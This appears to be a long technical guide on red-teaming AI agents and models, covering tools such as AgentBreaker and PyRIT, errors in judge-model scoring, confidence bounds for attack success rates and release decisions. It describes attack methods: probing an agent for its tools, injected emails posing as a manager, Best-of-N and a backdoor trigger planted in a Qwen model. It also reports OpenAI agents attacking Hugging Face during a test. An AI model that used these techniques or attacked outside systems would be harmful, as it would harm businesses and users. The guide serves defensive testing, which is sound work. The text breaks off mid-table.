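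In September, *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported on another Microsoft tool for finding weaknesses in agents, with leaks of customer data falling from 30% to 5.9%. A buyer should ask whether the 5.9% figure comes from new attacks or from ones the team had already fixed the agent against.

### NVIDIA's AgentBreaker

NVIDIA's researchers presented AgentBreaker, an open-source scanner for agents, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. SC Media (2026) reports that it works in four stages:

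1. Map the agent's purpose, its tools and what each tool can do.
2. Look for possible weaknesses.
3. Try to exploit them.
4. After a failure, change the attack and try again.

Much of the first stage is asking the agent about its tools. The researchers advise asking several times, in a new conversation each time, because an agent may omit some tools, or withhold them if the questions look like an attack. The attacker could question the shop's assistant the same way by email. If a reply reveals that the assistant can issue refunds up to a certain amount, the attacker knows to request one within that limit.

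AgentBreaker uses several language models as attackers to make its attacks more varied. A single attacker often got stuck, so other models recommend a new approach after each failure. Running so many models is expensive, so the researchers trained a small one, NVIDIA's own Nemotron-3-Nano, for the job. They couldn't find suitable training data, and building thousands of real agents to attack would have taken too long, so they had AI write 500 profiles of imaginary agents. They expanded these to 4,500 mock agents and kept 1,000 that were sufficiently different from one another. Attacks on the mock agents supplied about 5,000 training examples.

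| Attacking model | Exploit success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models, on average | 40% to 53% | 6.3% to 10% |
| Nemotron after the first training | 59.6% | Not reported |
| Nemotron after training on filtered examples | 66.1% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | 60.4% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.2% | 16.1% |

Filtering failed attacks, refusals and poor replies out of the examples raised Nemotron's exploit success rate by another 6.5 points. The researchers' claim that Nemotron outperformed Gemini is true only for that rate, because the two models tied on attack success. SC Media doesn't define either rate, and one is more than four times the other, so a vendor who quotes an AgentBreaker score should explain what counted as a success. If NVIDIA scored the models on mock agents like those in the training data, Nemotron's improvement may be smaller against real agents.

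The researchers say a run with the small model costs 75 to 125 times less than one with a leading commercial model. They estimate that testing the agents of Fortune 500 companies could cost just over $1,000 instead of $100,000, and cite a forecast of more than 150,000 agents by 2028. If the $100,000 covers all of them, the commercial model would cost only about 67 cents per agent, and most companies would save far more by reducing the staff time spent setting up each test and examining its results.

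### Cost, refusals and results that vary

Adaptive tests use at least two models for each message. If all 299 shop conversations run to five emails, the attacking model writes 1,495 emails and the assistant answers each one, which takes at least 2,990 model calls. At an invented price of three cents a call, that is about $90 for one technique and $900 for ten. A judge model would add more calls, but reading the ledger costs almost nothing. Time can be a tighter limit than money. In one of Microsoft's sample runs, both the target and the scorer repeatedly exceeded the service's rate limit and had to wait.

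Setting up the tests also takes work, and AI agents can now do some of it. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain language, then chooses attacks, runs them and scores the results. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with an attack success rate of 85%. A comprehensive assessment would take days. Llama Scout was also a mid-sized model and already a year old, so the result is better evidence of the agent's speed than of its effectiveness against newer models.

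Attacks that encoded the request succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 100% for role-play. Help Net Security suggests that Llama Scout was better at recognising encoded requests as attacks, but the model may instead have failed to decode some of them, as the older GPT-3 model in NVIDIA's example probably did.

The attacking model can also refuse to attack. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped create Counterfit, PyRIT and Dreadnode's agent, told Help Net Security that the model running the agent sometimes misclassifies legitimate testing as harmful and refuses to do it. The Cloud Security Alliance found that many established models reject requests to write attacks, so testers have to spend time finding one that will. NVIDIA's researchers report fewer refusals from the model they trained, which a company can also run on its own machines to keep its data private.

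A refusal by the attacker can look like resistance by the target. Suppose PyRIT runs 300 conversations and finds no forbidden refunds, but the attacking model refused to write a hostile email in 60 of them. The shop then has 240 clean attempts, not 300. The upper 95% confidence bound is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/240} \approx 1.2\%,$$

which misses the 1% mark. The tester should count the attacker's refusals separately and repeat those conversations with another model or with emails written by staff.

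Results also vary between runs because the attacker, the target and any judge model can each respond differently to the same text. PyRIT lets a tester fix the random seed for choosing techniques, but that doesn't fix the models' replies. If an attack works in 4% of conversations, a run of 50 conversations has a 13% chance of missing it ($0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$). Two runs may therefore differ by chance even if the assistant hasn't changed. Rubinlake advises against letting PyRIT's scores block a release automatically, and recommends scheduled runs whose findings an engineer reviews.

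### Isolating the test

A dummy ledger protects the shop's money, but an agent under attack may still cause other damage. If the test copy can send email to real addresses, a successful attack could send customers false refund notices. If the copy shares a password with the live system, the attack could reach real orders. The tester should give the copy its own accounts, made-up customers and a mailbox that delivers only to test addresses. The tester should also block any internet access the test doesn't need. These precautions became more urgent in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

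The attacking model needs the same restrictions, especially if it can use tools. PyRIT's stored conversations also need protection because they can contain working attacks and any private data the assistant revealed. Rubinlake recommends keeping them in an isolated environment with controlled access. Before the first attack, the tester can have the assistant pay one ordinary refund and check that it appears in the dummy ledger and nowhere else.

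## Judging responses and calculating attack success rates

The refund assistant paid out in 2% of its test conversations, but a scorer that read only its emails would have reported 8%. An attack success rate depends on the scorer as well as the target, so a tester needs to know how often the scorer is wrong and in which direction.

### How each kind of scorer goes wrong

String matching searches a reply for particular words, such as a refusal phrase or a marker that the attack tells the model to print. A judge model interprets the whole reply, while an action check examines what changed, for example in a ledger, instead of the text.

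| Scorer | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Asked for fake news, the model writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and labels it false. The reply has no refusal phrase, so it counts as a success. | The model agrees to write "unethical content", and the scorer takes the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal. |
| Judge model | The model refuses to explain how to hack a school's computers. The judge counts the refusal as a failure because it includes no way to report problems. | The model gives two answers, a refusal and a helpful one, and the judge counts only the refusal. |
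| Action check | The ledger shows a refund left over from an earlier conversation. | The assistant gives the attacker store credit, which the ledger doesn't record. |

The joke comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026). The other examples for string matching and judge models come from Brokman and colleagues, and the action-check examples are invented.

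PyRIT's first scorers were string matchers that looked for a leaked password or the word "Sorry". Microsoft's team later added judge models. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) reports that these models sometimes flagged replies that were off-topic or merely sounded dangerous, and that they missed harmful content that included disclaimers and polite words.

Action checks don't depend on wording, but they catch only the actions that the tester thought to look for. If no single record shows whether an attack worked, a judge model can read the agent's tool calls along with the conversation, as in Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*. In *SIRAJ* (2025), a judge that read agents' actions agreed with human labels on 94 of 100 cases. Testers also need separate figures for misses and false alarms, which this number doesn't provide.

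### Measured error rates

In 2024, Brokman and colleagues made an early measurement of these errors by running four scanners against four models with about 5,000 prompts and labelling more than 1,000 replies by hand. The largest margin of error was 26%, for one group of garak's prompts on Cohere's Command R model. They equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. CyberSecEval's code tests had a 19% margin of error on the same model, with a reported success rate of only 10%.

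Brokman and colleagues rated PyRIT's judge models the most reliable, but some of the figures behind that rating look wrong. They list a margin of 0.1% for a set of 20 PyRIT conversations, although one mistaken verdict out of 20 would be 5%. Some of the margins may be fractions printed as percentages, and correcting them would reduce PyRIT's advantage.

In *When Scanners Lie*, the same research group (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of garak. They scored the same replies from three models with garak's own detectors, which mostly match strings, and with a judge model, Grok-4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. With another model, GPT-5.2, as the reference, garak's detectors were right 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The reference is also imperfect, since its verdicts matched a human's on 93%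 of 200 replies.

| Attack category | garak's detectors | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2% | 94% |
| Malware generation | 21% | 95% |
| Hidden instructions | 89% | 91% |
| Replay of leaked text | 88% | 79% |

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the detector and the reference were probably using different definitions of success. Replacing the few worst detectors with Grok raised overall accuracy to 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Replacing all the detectors cost $5.25. Accuracy on hidden instructions, the category that matters most to the shop, rose by only two percentage points, though they made up almost half of the judge's input.

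### Judge models under attack

Developers usually validate judge models on ordinary collections of harmful and harmless replies, but replies to attacks are often stranger. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 2,746 replies to attacks, half of them harmful, and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

Judges may still be useful in an ordinary scan despite that result. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any scorer gets right. Only 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled replies (22%) were harmful, so a single flag can be weak evidence that a reply is harmful.

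Some attacks also benefit from a judge's mistakes. Best-of-N sends many variations of a prompt and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, an attack that gets 100 harmless replies has an 87% chance of at least one false success ($1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$). In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms. PyRIT's conversations have the same weakness because they stop at the first reply scored as a success.

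Using several judges doesn't reliably solve this, because they can share a weakness. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of the replies raised a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered harmful replies specifically to fool the judges, some judges classified every one as safe.

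### When two rates can be compared

Wan and colleagues applied eight scorers to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. One researcher had labelled 48 of the replies as successful attacks. The table shows four of the scorers and their overall rates, calculated from the counts.

| Scorer | Missed, of 48 successes | False alarms, of 992 failures | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.6% |
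| String matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation missed almost three-quarters of the successful attacks, but its false alarms happened to offset those misses, so its attack success rate is the closest of the four to the rate from human judgments.

A buyer could pick either Llama-2 or Llama-3 as the safer model, depending on the scorer. Human labels put the attack success rate at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, partly because it flagged Llama-3 refusals that mentioned bombs. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, partly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama-3.

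Scoring errors can distort a comparison of attack success rates even when overall accuracy is the same for both systems, whether one judge scores both or each has its own. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On one system, the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the other, it detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 46%.

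Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and both measure it accurately. Many published comparisons fail on the first point. In one of their examples, a paper reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older attack on 31%. The new attack had 392 chances at each request and the older one had a single chance. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

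$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success in $K = 392$ attempts is 98%, so even a poor attack can score highly with enough attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes replies very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, though with a slightly different judge.

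Test sets can also inflate the attack success rate by including requests that the model's provider allows. One set of supposedly forbidden requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. A model that answers it breaks none of its provider's rules, but the answer counts as a successful attack.

### Correcting for scorer error

If a tester knows how often the scorer errs, they can estimate the true rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the scorer flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that it leaves unflagged. For a true success rate $\theta$, the scorer flags some real successes and some failures, so the observed rate is

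$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models.

Suppose a scan reports a 12% success rate. Take the sensitivity of 0.63 from Brokman and colleagues' worst case and assume a specificity of 0.98, about what Llama Guard 3 achieved in Wan and colleagues' test. The estimate is

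$$\frac{0.12 + 0.98 - 1}{0.63 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.61} \approx 16\%.$$

In a run of 1,000 replies, that would mean about 164 successes. The scorer would have caught 103 of them, missed 61, and added 17 false alarms. The answer depends heavily on the assumed specificity:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 12% |
| 0.90 | 4% |

Specificity matters so much because most attacks in a typical scan fail, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. This scorer would be a poor way to check a 1% pass mark, because at a true success rate of 1% it would report 2.6%, and three-quarters of its hits would be false.

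The correction also assumes that the scorer does better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the formula's denominator is small. For OpenAI Moderation in Wan and colleagues' test, the denominator was only about 0.23, so dividing by it would more than quadruple any error in the numerator. The formula can also give a negative rate when the scorer flags a smaller share of replies than its false-alarm rate.

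### Getting the two inputs from hand-labelled replies

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the tester needs replies that people have labelled:

1. Write down what counts as a success before anyone starts labelling.
2. Collect replies to similar attacks on a similar target, including replies that the scorer did not flag. A sample of flagged replies alone cannot reveal any misses.
3. Have people label the replies without seeing the scorer's verdicts.
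4. Divide the number of successes that the scorer flagged by the number of successes. This is the sensitivity.
5. Divide the number of failures that it left unflagged by the number of failures. This is the specificity.

Suppose people label 100 successes and 200 failures. The scorer flags 63 of the successes and leaves 196 of the failures unflagged, so it correctly classifies 0.63 of successes and 0.98 of failures. If the scan with the 12% rate had 1,000 replies, the 95% interval for that uncorrected rate runs from 10% to 14%, which excludes the corrected estimate. The interval for the corrected rate is wider, about 11% to 21%, because the uncorrected rate and both scorer rates are uncertain.

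A bootstrap can estimate such an interval if it resamples all three inputs each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, did this 10,000 times for a judge model that had correctly labeled 61 of 70 positive cases and 91 of 94 negative ones.

Instead of correcting the scorer's results, the tester could hand-label 300 random replies from the scan itself. This would give an estimate of about 16%, plus or minus four points, which is slightly more precise than the corrected one. The correction saves work only when the tester can reuse the labelled set for many scans. But reuse requires the scorer to make the same errors on every target, and Wan and colleagues' results show that its errors can differ even between two models from the same family.

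Microsoft and garak's developers both publish accuracy figures for some of their scorers. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a file that lists sensitivity as "hit recall" and specificity as "pass recall". Language models supplied some of the labels used to calculate these figures, and some detectors have no figures.

For PyRIT's scorers, Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives recall, which is the same as sensitivity, and precision, the share of flagged replies that are real successes. Precision depends on how common successes are, and they make up almost half of the replies in Microsoft's test set. One scorer, which counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, has a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.76. Together with its accuracy of 83%, these figures imply a specificity of only about 0.72. If 2% of attacks on a target succeeded, this scorer would report a success rate of about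 30%. Another scorer, which checks whether the reply achieved the objective, has a recall of 0.70 and an implied specificity of 0.92, and would report about 10%. The errors might be smaller in a real scan with many plain refusals, but neither scorer is suitable for measuring rare successes without a correction.

Human labels contain errors too. Wan and colleagues' annotator could tell whether a piece of code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Having two people label the same replies at least shows how often they disagree.

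### The refund assistant's result

The shop avoids most of these problems by checking the ledger. After the first test failed, it rewrites the assistant's instructions and searches again for the technique that works best against the new version. It then runs 300 new conversations with that technique, each about a different order that is too old to refund. The ledger shows no refunds. (These results are invented, like the earlier ones.)

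With no successes in $n$ independent conversations, the upper 95% bound on the true success rate is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.99\%.$$

This is just below 1%, so the assistant meets its pass mark, but a small weakness in the scorer could change the result. If the ledger check missed one unauthorised payment in ten, the bound would rise to $0.99\%/0.9 = 1.1\%$, and the shop would need 332 clean conversations instead of 299 to pass. To rule this out, the tester should make each kind of payment the shop's system allows, including partial refunds and store credit, and confirm that the check finds it.

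A pass also doesn't mean that an attacker will probably fail. The true rate could still be almost 1%, which would give an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts the same 63% chance of a refund as before ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

### Why attempts are not independent

Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts are often not independent because they have something in common, such as the same excuse, model or attacker.

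In the test, shared causes make the evidence weaker. Suppose the shop had instead written 30 emails and sent each one ten times, like garak's repeated prompts. Let $r$ be the correlation between the results of two conversations that use the same email. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent conversations that the 300 are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{300}{1 + (10 - 1)r}.$$

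| Correlation $r$ | Worth this many independent conversations | Approximate upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 would make the assistant fail. The shop can't estimate the correlation from a run with no successes, because every result is the same, so it has to use an earlier run for the estimate or put a new email in every conversation. When a run includes successes, the tester can use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlated results. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has them built in.

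Even new emails can share a cause. The same attacking model wrote all of the shop's emails with the same technique, so the 0.99% bound applies only to attacks from that model using that technique. A person with a different approach could succeed much more often.

If attempts are not independent, the attacker's chance of success can be higher or lower than 63%. Suppose 1% of possible emails always work and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one email 100 times has a 1% chance of getting a refund, while one who writes 100 different emails has a 63% chance. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect with Llama 2. Making its replies more random barely changed the average success rate of a single attempt at most settings, but it gave more requests a small chance of working, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose.

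The 63% is a useful illustration but not a forecast. Attackers also learn, so their success rate may rise. If it is 1% for the first 50 attempts and 3% for the next 50, the chance of at least one refund is 87%. After one success, the attacker can resend or share the winning email, so later attempts may succeed almost every time. But if the shop blocks the sender after ten failed requests, the attacker may never reach the hundredth attempt.

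### What to report with a success rate

Wan and colleagues found that 23 of 76 papers on attacking language models gave no definition of harm, and only five developed their own. To interpret a success rate, a reader needs the definition of success and the details listed in this table, with the refund assistant's entries as an example.

| Detail | The refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Unit counted | Conversations of up to five emails |
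| Attempts per goal | One conversation for each of 300 old orders |
| Scorer | A check of the dummy ledger for any payment on the order |
| Scorer's error | Found every kind of payment the shop's system can make; no false alarms in ordinary conversations |
| Rate and interval | 0 of 300; upper 95% bound 0.99% if the conversations are independent |

If a judge model does the scoring, the report also needs the judge's prompt, its version and the cut-off score for counting an attack as successful. In Wan and colleagues' test, one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when ratings of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did. Chouldechova and colleagues add that a report comparing several targets or attacks should give the judge's error separately for each one.

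## Using test results to decide on release

The upload screener scored 31%, below its pass mark of 50%, and the refund assistant narrowly passed. The site and the shop need a procedure for using these results to decide on release. Without one, a team under pressure to ship can keep changing the model and rerunning the test until it passes.

### Six steps from a first score to a decision

1. Baseline: test the current version, and save the settings, the attacks and every result.
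2. Fix: change the model, its instructions or the system around it.
3. Rerun: repeat the first test with the same settings, to learn whether the fix works on the attacks that prompted it.
4. Fresh attacks: test with attacks that nobody used while working on the fix.
5. Legitimate use: check that ordinary requests still get the right response.
6. Decision: someone with the authority to stop the release compares the results with the marks that the team wrote down beforehand.

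A fix can pass the rerun and still fail against new attacks. Suppose the shop tells its assistant to ignore emails that claim to come from the manager. The old attack, which made that claim, now fails, but an email that claims to come from the payment company may still work. Once the shop has used that second attack to improve the instructions, it needs new attacks for the next round of testing.

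The shop has already rewritten its assistant's instructions and tested the new version against the strongest attack it could find. It still has to repeat the original attack and test customers who are owed a refund. Here are all the results, which are invented:

| Test | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 6 of 300 got a forbidden refund | 0 of 300 |
| Strongest attack on the new version | Not run | 0 of 300 |
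| Customers owed a refund | 291 of 300 got it | 282 of 300 got it |

The rewrite turned away nine more genuine customers in 300. The shop had set a minimum of 90% for this test, so 94% is acceptable.

The person deciding should also ask how many times the team ran the final test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test conversations without a failure. If the team makes ten trivial changes and retests after each, the chance of at least one run without failures rises to about 40%.

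Testing with the same settings includes testing the same model file. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to the paper, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting how well it does its tasks. If a company tests the full model but ships a compressed copy, the test results may not apply to that copy.

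Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend using cryptographic signatures to confirm that a file matches the one its developer published. Behavioural tests can't replace this check. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, causing the model to disclose project credentials when a trigger appeared. A tester who didn't know the trigger would probably have found nothing. But a signature proves only where a file came from, and a dishonest developer can sign a backdoored model.

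For the records, Red Hat groups related test runs so that a team can compare them across models, configurations and dates.

### What the companies report about their own models

In a review of its red team's work on more than 100 products, Microsoft recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, which it calls "break-fix" cycles. It used them on Phi-3, a family of small language models. The goal is to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain, which gives a team a sensible reason to stop at some point. The review doesn't claim that the cycles ever make a model safe.

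NVIDIA uses garak in a similar procedure. The recipe in *safety for agentic ai* starts with a garak scan, and the company compares the results with its own thresholds. It then trains the model on safety data and puts NeMo Guardrails around it. If the safety data resembles garak's prompts, a second scan will partly measure the model's familiarity with them, so this procedure also needs new attacks.

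Scale AI, which sells training services for AI models, published more detailed figures for two of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models in *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026). Every test in the paper pairs requests the model should refuse with similar ones it should answer.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning: risk score on dangerous requests (lower is better) | 25.8 | 15.3 |
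| Lightning: harmless look-alikes refused | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Bolt: requests to profile people declined | 8% | 59% |
| Bolt: lawful versions of those requests completed | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Bolt: planted instructions to waste computation ignored | 47% | 93% |

The first two rows come from FORTRESS, Scale AI's test of how models respond to requests that threaten national security or public safety. According to *Fortress*, a panel of judge models grades each reply against criteria written for that request, so the risk score is not an attack success rate.

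The first stage of Lightning's training cut the risk score to 20.8 without adding refusals. The later stages cut it by another 5.5 points but caused all the extra refusals. NVIDIA or a customer could reasonably prefer the version from the first stage, especially for analysts whose legitimate questions often sound alarming. The extra refusals would be less frequent in ordinary use than on FORTRESS, where they rose by 4.5 points, because FORTRESS uses harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones.

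The table's figures for Lightning are for "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it answers. With thinking off, training reduced the risk score from 56.4 to 38.1, which is still worse than the untrained model's score with thinking on. A company might approve Lightning based on the score of 15.3 and then turn thinking off to save money, so the approval should specify the setting.

Scale also tested Bolt on something close to a fresh attack set, using requests from two areas it had left out of the profiling training, tenant screening and enforcement. The improvement carried over, but Bolt still declined only 54% of these requests. The training took 27 hours of graphics-processor time and cost about $186, so expense is not a good reason to skip a second round.

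Scale wrote the profiling test, trained and scored the model, and has a service to sell. Someone outside Scale would need to write new profiling requests to show that the improvement doesn't depend on Scale's way of writing them.

Meta has used CyberSecEval to measure its Llama models, but a bad score did not stop it from releasing Llama 3. Its *CYBERSECEVAL 2* paper of April 2024 covered Llama 3, which Meta released that month, and reported that prompt injections succeeded at least a quarter of the time against every model tested. Publishing such results is useful to buyers, but they can't tell from a vendor's statement that it "tests with CyberSecEval" whether any score would have made it hold the model back.

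Defence agencies have mostly supported tools for testing classifiers. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded work on ART and on the Armory test harness. IBM developed HEART (Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) for a US Department of Defense programme that builds shared tools for testing AI. HEART is good evidence that ART can fit into a formal testing process, but a civilian buyer can't learn from it what score a military system must reach.

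### What outsiders have checked

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests models from many developers and publishes the results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's prompt injections compromised NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, the highest rate of any model. The lowest rate was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, those rates would correspond to about 17% and 0.16% per attack.

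Gray Swan tested a different Nemotron model with different attacks, so its result doesn't contradict Scale's figures. But a buyer shouldn't assume that Scale's improvements apply to the whole Nemotron family. Gray Swan is developing 12 safety tests with NVIDIA, but says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An NVIDIA model came last, so favouritism towards the company seems unlikely.

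FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has proposed a minimum standard for the safeguards on leading models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran 1,500 combinations of publicly known jailbreak techniques against each of four models to find universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

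FAR.AI says that meeting its standard doesn't make a model secure, but failing it means that known techniques can break the model. A buyer can likewise treat a failed test as a good reason to reject a model and a passed test as a weak reason to approve one.

Both organisations test models that are already available. Their results don't show which failures a developer knew about at release, or whether anyone at the company could have blocked the release.

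### Model Risk Bench

NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench on 1 December 2026 as a set of tools for finding a model's weaknesses, training them away and measuring the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA developed it with Microsoft and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that NVIDIA started in July. The suite is free to download from GitHub, and has four main parts:

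- Risk definitions. Help Net Security reports that the taxonomy in Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper lists 30 specific risks under five headings: bias, content, data protection, cybersecurity, and how people and AI interact. Anyone can propose changes.
- Evaluations. Some of the risks had no public test, according to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026), so Scale wrote new ones.
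- Training after the model's main training, to reduce the weaknesses that the evaluations find. Scale's work on Nemotron is an example.
- Detection and control. IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* lists models and tools from Cisco for code security, personal data and tracing where a model came from. Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on software that looks for harmful intent in a model's internal activations.

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public ranking of open-weight and proprietary models, also uses the taxonomy. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the index and tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't do well overall by refusing everything.

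The suite is too new to have a track record, but its shared list of risks makes it easier for a buyer to notice what a vendor has left out. If a vendor reports on 12 of the 30 risks, the buyer can ask about the other 18. Public tests also let outsiders rerun a vendor's evaluation.

The same openness lets developers train on the tests, and Model Risk Bench supplies the training methods alongside them. NVIDIA also helped write the risk definitions, leads the suite and makes models that the index can rank. Having an independent company run the index reduces this conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the choice of risks affects whose models do well. A buyer should therefore give more weight to results on private or newly written tests.

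The joint paper is mainly about models, and Help Net Security reports that later papers will cover the applications built around them. The shop could use the index to shortlist a model for its assistant, but it would still have to test whether an email can make the finished assistant issue a refund.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems include those used for hiring or deciding who gets credit, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

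An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 15 leaves it to the provider to show that its level of robustness is appropriate. It does not name a tool or set a minimum score, so a vendor is wrong to claim that a toolkit has certified its product under the article. The European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness. A robust accuracy score from ART can support the provider's case, but only if the provider also states the threat model and justifies the pass mark.

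Neither the upload screener nor the refund assistant appears to be high-risk, since the Act's list covers classifiers that decide who gets a mortgage but not ordinary content moderation or shop refunds.

In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to evaluate and document a system's security and resilience, decide whether deployment should go ahead, and record the risks that remain. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept. It also publishes Dioptra, software for testing models, but the framework doesn't require its use. Under either document, the owners of the screener and the assistant would still have to set the pass marks themselves.

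### The upload screener stays out of service

The screener fails because someone with a leaked copy could get 690 of the 1,000 forbidden pictures past it, and the site had planned for 500 at most. The 690 include the 60 that it passes without any attack.

Some quick fixes would improve the test result without improving the screener. The developers could remove the constant that multiplies its scores, which would make ordinary PGD work again. But multiplying both scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is higher, so every adversarial picture would still pass. The site could also send pictures to a moderator whenever the screener's confidence is low, but an attacker with a copy of the screener can keep altering a picture until it is classified as harmless with high confidence.

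Adversarial training is a more promising fix, although it will probably reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. After retraining, the site should repeat all six steps with forbidden pictures that the developers haven't used. It will also need a new adaptive attack, because the current one targets a weakness of the old model and may not suit the retrained one.

If the site already used an older screener that scored 12% on the same test, the new one would still be an improvement. The person deciding could then approve it as a stopgap, with extra moderation and a written end date. But this site has only moderators, so they should keep checking every picture that could go live. The screener can still remove obviously forbidden pictures first, provided that uploaders can appeal.

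### The refund assistant goes live with limits

The assistant meets its limit of a 1% attack success rate per attempt, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts could still have a 63% chance of getting at least one refund. The shop can require a stricter test or make repeated attempts less profitable.

Suppose it wants the chance of any refund in 100 attempts to stay below 5%. The success rate per attempt must then be below about 0.05%, and the number of clean conversations it needs is

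$$n = 100 \times \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 5{,}841.$$

At the earlier price of three cents per model call and ten calls per conversation, this would cost about $1,750. The shop could afford it, but the result would still cover only one technique and one attacking model.

Limits in the payment system are a better use of the shop's effort, because they work even when the assistant is completely fooled. The Microsoft and NVIDIA paper similarly recommends controls that a company can update quickly, including rate limits and human oversight, because retraining may lag behind new threats. The shop chooses four limits:

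| Limit | What it prevents | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
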